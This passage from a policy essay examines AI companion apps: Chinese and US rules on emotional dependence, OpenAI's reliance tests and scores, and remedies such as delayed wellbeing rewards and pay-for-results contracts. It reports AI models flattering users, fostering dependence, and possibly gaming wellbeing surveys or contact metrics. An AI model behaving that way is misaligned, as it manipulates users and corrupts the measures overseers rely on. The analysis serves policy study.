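Meanwhile, the robot maker UBTech launched a line of lifelike humanoid robots for emotional companionship on 30 June, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. *Legal Daily* describes a late-June launch by a brand it doesn't name, at which orders passed 13,000 before the event ended. UBTech told *Southern Metropolis Daily* that its robots are for adults and offer companionship, "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner". The company apparently sees a market for companionship that stays within the rules, although buyers may see the relationship differently.

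### Does the state want the industry without the harm?

The text of the Interim Measures fits this explanation best. The agencies encourage innovation in the same document that bans inducing dependence. When they revised the draft, they added childcare to the uses they want companies to expand. China Daily reported that the official announcement in April supported "well-aligned use" in areas such as elderly care.

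When the Cyberspace Administration published the draft rules, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology cited the AI Plus Opinions as background, including their call for companion applications, and then listed emotional dependence and social withdrawal among the risks. So at least one government adviser presented the rules as part of the growth policy rather than a correction to it. Chen Liang, another law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told *Economic Information Daily* that the rules would push companies away from maximising user stickiness and towards healthier products.

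That is a hope about how companies will respond. A company may earn less from a user who sees his friends more often, and the agencies have not offered to cover any lost revenue.

### Do departments pull in different directions?

The signatures don't support a simple version of this explanation, in which the economic ministries promote companions while the internet regulator tries to restrain them. The Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the industry ministry all signed both the Interim Measures in April and the AI Plus Consumption Opinions in June. The bodies with the strongest interest in growth have therefore formally agreed to the ban on inducing dependence, and the regulator has formally agreed to promote companion robots.

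It is more plausible that a ministry could sign both documents and then judge its staff by only one of them. The official who runs a consumption programme may need to report higher sales, while a colleague in the cyberspace office may need to report fewer scandals. Neither has to measure whether people are becoming reliant on AI. The Ministry of Commerce, which led the consumption policy, and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which oversees elder care, didn't sign the Interim Measures.

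The changes to the draft could also reflect bargaining. The Cyberspace Administration published the draft alone, and after four more bodies joined, the ban on simulated relatives disappeared and the limits on training data loosened. Companies and members of the public had also commented on the draft, which might equally explain the changes. The final text was tougher on flattery and on romance for minors, so the economic bodies didn't simply weaken it.

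### Do the rules serve birth-rate or social-control aims?

*China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that many users suspect the government wants them to have children instead of virtual boyfriends. In the ABC News report, Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, says the government bans any app that keeps women too absorbed to have children.

The suspicion that the rules are meant to raise the birth rate has some basis, because the government does encourage people to have more children, and the rules protect "real relationships" for adults as well as minors. But the rules are poorly suited to that goal. They ban virtual partners only for people under 18, whom the government isn't encouraging to have children. If births were the main concern, officials would probably have restricted romance apps for women in their twenties. Instead, ByteDance openly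 directed its users to another character app. Some officials may have had the birth rate in mind, but the only evidence is users' guesses.

The evidence that social control is one of the aims is firmer. Companies may not generate content that incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism", a term for accounts of history that challenge the party's own. Their training data must fit socialist core values. They must also keep logs and require users to register and give their age and other necessary information, such as an emergency contact. A person who confides in a companion therefore does so on a service that the state supervises closely.

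However, China applies similar political controls to other AI services, and those controls don't explain why the agencies wrote rules about goodbyes, flattery and two-hour sessions. The rules seem to combine the political controls standard in Chinese internet regulation with a specific concern about dependence.

### California and New York

California and New York regulate AI companions without having set out to expand the industry. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and protect them from sexually explicit material. New York's companion law requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer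 users to crisis services, and regularly remind users that they are talking to a computer.

Neither law forbids companies from making adults emotionally dependent. According to Just Security, no American statute does so in the way China's rules do. Oregon and Washington will go somewhat further from January 2027 by banning certain manipulative tactics, such as messages in which a character acts abandoned, but those bans protect only minors.

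China promotes AI companionship, yet its rules on adult dependence are stricter, at least as written, than those in the United States. This is weak evidence about the effect of a growth target, because China regulates most online services more heavily than the United States does. It does show that a state can have both a growth target and a ban on encouraging dependence, and that an American company can have a strong incentive to encourage dependence without any such target.

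The man's Friday conversation would be much the same in either country. In California, a company can let its character advise him to stay home if it has made clear that the character is an AI. In China, the same advice could be part of a violation if an official showed that the app had flattered him excessively, that he had come to depend on it, and perhaps that he had lost a friend as a result.

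## What could weaken the incentive to flatter while the growth target stands?

A company is less likely to release a flattering model if the model first has to pass a test for flattery. OpenAI already tests its models for a related problem, emotional reliance, and its results are stronger evidence than exists for any other remedy. Paying companies for their users' wellbeing, or judging officials by it, would act more directly on companies' incentive to build flattering models, but either approach has hardly been tried with AI companions. A government could do all of this and keep its growth target.

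### Testing for reliance before release

In October 2025, six months after it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. By September 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the same rate, at least 1.5 million of them would show these signs.

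That number is unreliable. If the detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. The detector would also miss anyone who relies on ChatGPT without typing anything that shows it.

The early tests used long, difficult conversations. OpenAI typically included bad replies from older models in them to see whether the new model would continue the same way. GPT-5's score for following the company's guidelines on emotional reliance rose from 50.7 per cent in August 2025 to 97.6 per cent in October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

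Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, with 42 per cent fewer bad replies from the October model than from GPT-4o. The automated scores imply 95 per cent fewer than from the August model. The comparisons used different older models, which may explain part of the gap. But the automated scores are probably also generous, because the company trained the model on its own guidelines and then graded it by the same ones.

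OpenAI now also uses simulated users, who react to what the model writes and try to draw it into bad replies. The score is the share of the model's replies that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these results for emotional reliance:

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
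| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

GPT-5.5 broke the policy nearly six times as often as GPT-5.4, but OpenAI still released it. The figures for older models come from later retests, so the company may have seen a slightly different number before the release. Even so, the test seems to serve more to warn OpenAI of a problem than to block a release.

A faster model, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 96.3 per cent, down from 99.5 per cent for its predecessor. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no increase in bad replies when OpenAI tried the model on real users. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

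A model with a high score can still break the policy at some point in a long conversation. If GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 4.7 per cent of replies, and replies were independent, 62 per cent of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply. The true share is probably much lower, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations.

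A test would weaken the incentive more if models that failed it could not be released. In the earlier example, a company that chose among five versions by next-day returns released a flattering one 67 per cent of the time. With a test that catches and excludes four in five flattering versions, the figure falls to 18 per cent. The remaining flattery would be the kind the test misses, so the testers would have to keep changing the test.

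The advice to skip dinner might well pass OpenAI's current test, because it doesn't claim the character is better than a friend or ask the man to give anyone up. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company's mental health measures check only whether the model violated a policy. OpenAI has acknowledged the related problem that most tests in this area focus on emergencies. In September 2026 it published MentalHealthBench, which also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published two weeks later, has a section on the benchmark.

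Outside testers could make the scores more credible. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent research group, published the results of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces that most testers use. The evaluation covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, not emotional reliance, but testers could use a similar method for companion apps.

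### Written rules, and who can afford them

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic. In October 2025, it revised the document to make explicit that models should support users' relationships with other people. OpenAI also says that its models shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it believes are under 18, or present themselves to these users as a substitute for real relationships.

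Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, rules out flattery and trying to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. On Friday that would mean sympathising with the man and still mentioning his friend.

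Using these rules in training can counter the incentive to please users in the moment. But OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a flattering version of GPT-4o. A written rule has little effect if the training rewards and the release decision both favour a model that breaks it.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also adopt such rules more easily than a companion app company could. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and developers, who mainly want code and office work. OpenAI sells flat-fee subscriptions to people who use ChatGPT for many things, so an extra hour of conversation costs the company money. If ChatGPT sends the man to dinner, he may still need it on Monday for a spreadsheet. Xingye sells only companionship, so it would lose an evening of business by doing the same.

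OpenAI's incentives are mixed, though. In the month it announced the reliance test, the head of ChatGPT was asking staff to increase daily users by 5 per cent. In August 2026 the company removed the limit on text conversations for free users, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

The journalist Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but leaves adults exposed because the harms are profitable. His best example is that the teen version isn't allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user. OpenAI could easily make that the default for adults too. But the teen version may not be as safe as his argument assumes. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, Common Sense Media, gave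 it that rating after testing it and finding failures in five areas.

### Rewarding what happens weeks later

A developer could also change the reward. It could ask the man how he is a month later, instead of whether he liked the reply on Friday, and train the model on his answer. Flattery that pleases people at the time but leaves them worse off would then score badly.

The difficulty is working out which reply made the difference. In a month he might exchange 900 messages with the app, change jobs and catch the flu. Statisticians have a rough rule for how many people an experiment needs:

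people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, and the rule gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. If a single reply shifts someone's wellbeing a month later by 0.005 standard deviations (an invented figure, but probably not an underestimate), each group would need 640,000 people, far too many for this to be a practical way to judge individual replies.

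Comparing whole versions of a model is much easier. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that size requires 1,600 people in each group. Detecting the smaller difference of 0.06 that Kirk and colleagues found between personal and political conversations requires about 4,400. A popular app gains that many users in an hour or so. The company could keep training on quick signals and use the slower measure to choose which version to release.

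Delay is a more serious drawback, because a company that waits a month for each result can't run the two-day tests that some developers use now. But Meta took about 15 months to go through 15 versions of its social characters, so a four-week check wouldn't have slowed it down much.

The company would also have to survey people who had stopped using the app. Suppose it gives a candid version to 1,000 people and a flattering version to another 1,000, then asks them all to rate their lives out of 10.

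| | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| People who left | 300, averaging 8.0 | 100, averaging 8.0 |
| People who stayed | 700, averaging 6.0 | 900, averaging 6.2 |
| Everyone | 6.6 | 6.4 |

If the company surveys only current users, the flattering version scores higher. The candid version did more good, partly by helping 300 people until they no longer wanted the app, but the survey misses them. Someone would have to pay them to answer, because they have no other reason to.

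A cheaper option is to ask users, a day or a week later, whether they still endorse what the model told them. Anthropic's research offers some support for this. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model was weakening users' judgement, for example by confirming a delusion or deciding for them who was at fault in a relationship. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users rated potentially harmful conversations higher than others. Ratings fell below average, however, when users seemed to have acted on the advice or adopted the model's judgements.

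The exception was people who had come to believe something false and acted on it, who kept rating the conversations highly. So reflection can catch advice that people come to regret, but it will miss flattery that has changed what they believe. Someone who never apologised after a quarrel because a model told him he was right may still think a month later that the advice was good.

A model could also learn to raise the survey score directly. A model that talks to people every day can tell them they are doing well just before the survey. Williams and colleagues' models learned to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else, and a month's delay wouldn't rule that out.

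### Paying for results

When a city buys companion robots, it could pay part of the price only if users do well. The company would then lose money by making its robot a substitute for other people.

The bonus has to be large enough to outweigh the income from longer use. Suppose a company earns 10,000 won a month for each doll in use, and users keep the doll for 20 months on average. Making the doll clingier would extend that to 24 months but reduce visits from family. Without a bonus, the clingy doll brings in 240,000 won and the ordinary one 200,000. If the city adds 1,000 won for every month in which the user keeps up her contact with other people, the ordinary doll brings in 220,000 won, which is still less than the clingy one. The bonus has to exceed 2,000 won a month before the company earns more from the ordinary doll.

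If the city pays for lower loneliness scores, Goodhart's law applies, because the easiest way for the company to lower them is to enrol people at a bad moment. Suppose people average 44 on a 20-to-80 loneliness scale, and scores taken six months apart have a correlation of 0.7. People who average 56 when they enrol will average about 52.4 six months later without any help, because some of them were having an unusually bad week when they enrolled. That fall of 3.6 points is larger than the 2.7-point fall in the six-month study of Hyodol users.

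The company could also have the doll ask the survey questions. The doll calls its owner Grandma, so she is unlikely to tell it that it hasn't helped.

Paying for human contact also has loopholes. A doll could place a ten-second call to a woman's daughter every morning, and the record would show seven contacts a week where there used to be one long visit. The city could count only visits and calls above a certain length, and check a sample with the families. But some people have good reasons to avoid their relatives, so the contract should count contact with anyone the user wants to see.

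A fair comparison would reduce most of these problems. A city that receives 200 dolls over a year could draw lots to decide who gets one first, have an outside group survey everyone, and base payment on the difference in survey results between those with a doll and those still waiting. This would add little burden, since most cities can't deliver all their dolls at once anyway. It would also produce the controlled evidence that the larger Hyodol studies lacked.

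The remedy only covers products that public bodies buy. A government could extend it a little by holding back part of a consumer subsidy until a survey six months after the sale, though companies would probably sell fewer robots as a result. Even then, the remedy wouldn't cover an app that a 25-year-old pays for himself.

### Counting more than sales

Officials who promote AI companions now have figures for adoption, spending and tokens, but no comparable figures for users' wellbeing. If a pilot city had to report both, its officials would have some reason to care whether a popular product was isolating people. Five indicators would cover most of what matters.

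| Indicator | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loneliness and wellbeing | Survey a random sample of new users when they start and after 3 and 12 months, including those who quit, alongside similar non-users | Users and non-users may differ in ways the survey misses |
| Harmful dependence | Ask the same people how they cope when the companion is unavailable and what they have given up for it | Reliant people may not recognise or admit it |
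| Time with other people | Add a question about AI companions to a time-use survey, in which people keep a diary of their day | Diaries record hours, not how good the company was |
| Excessive agreement | Run the earlier test with paired messages on each app | Companies may recognise and prepare for the test |
| Pressure to stay | Have testers say goodbye to popular characters several hundred times | Apps may use other tactics, such as late-night notifications |

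An outside body should collect the data, because a company that measures its own users' dependence has a reason to find little of it. The statistics office could run the surveys, and a testing institute could handle the other two. A sample of 10,000 users would be large enough for most purposes. If 3 per cent of them were harmfully dependent, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points. The sample would be too small for a problem that affects only 0.15 per cent of users, the rate OpenAI reported, because only about 15 people in the sample would have it.

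The safety assessments that Chinese companies file must already include how much time users spend on their products, so the Cyberspace Administration could add dependence to the form without a new law.

Publishing indicators of dependence doesn't make officials act on them. A mayor whose promotion depends on consumer spending can report a rise in dependence and still celebrate record sales. The indicators would change behaviour only if the central government used them to decide which cities keep their grants. Officials would then have a reason to manipulate the figures, which is another argument for having someone else measure dependence.

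### May an adult choose to be flattered?

Adults spend money on things that aren't good for them, and many would object to a government deciding how honest their companion must be. Most people who picked the flattering chatbot in the unlabelled comparison didn't say its advice was the most useful, so many of them seem to have known roughly what they were choosing. A widower who wants a character to admire his cooking isn't making a mistake that anyone needs to correct.

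The objection is strong against a ban on flattery but weaker against the remedies above, which mostly change what companies and officials gain from flattery. For example, if a government doesn't subsidise flattering companions, people can still buy them.

It also matters whether the user chose the character. A user who sets it to "always on my side" knows to discount its praise. But if a company chose that character because it brought more users back the next day, and describes it as a caring friend, the user hasn't agreed to be flattered. Companies could offer a setting for how much the character disagrees, with a candid default and a plain description of the alternatives. Users who want less disagreement could change it in a few seconds.

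A person's own preferences can also conflict. Someone might decide on Sunday to spend an hour a night on the app and then spend three, and a company that charges by the minute earns more by serving the later preference. The app could let people set a time limit that lifts only the day after they ask to remove it. That would respect their choice better than a compulsory limit or no limit.

Flattery can also harm people who didn't choose the model, such as a friend who never gets an apology because the model told the user they were right. That isn't enough to justify controlling what adults may hear in private, since human friends also take our side when we are wrong, but it is a reason for governments to look beyond user satisfaction when they judge a model's benefits.

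The argument that people should be free to choose an AI companion that flatters them is weakest for children and people with dementia, who may not understand what they are talking to. It is strongest for a contented adult who knows that his companion flatters him, has given up his friends and doesn't want them back. A government could reasonably make sure that he knows what the product does and can easily stop using it, but not interfere further.

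### Which remedies have the most evidence?

The first measure is to test models before release for replies that encourage emotional reliance. OpenAI has shown that a developer can measure such replies and greatly reduce them in a couple of months, and clinicians confirmed part of the improvement. This evidence covers only what the model writes, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT's users see more of their friends as a result. It also comes from a company whose business doesn't depend on companionship. The companies with the most to lose from such a test are the least likely to adopt it voluntarily, so regulators or app stores would probably have to require it.

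The second option is to choose between model versions by how users feel weeks later. This is practical to measure, since researchers have run four-week trials with enough people to find small effects. But no company has released a less popular model because users were better off with it.

A third option is for cities to pay companies by results. The incentive is simple, and cities already survey the people who receive their dolls. But those surveys were done under ordinary purchases, where the company had nothing to gain from a good score, and they may become much less reliable once payment depends on them.

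Reporting wellbeing alongside sales has the least evidence of changing what companies do. It may still be the best place for a government to start, because without wellbeing figures a city can't pay for results and a regulator can't tell whether a release test has helped anyone.
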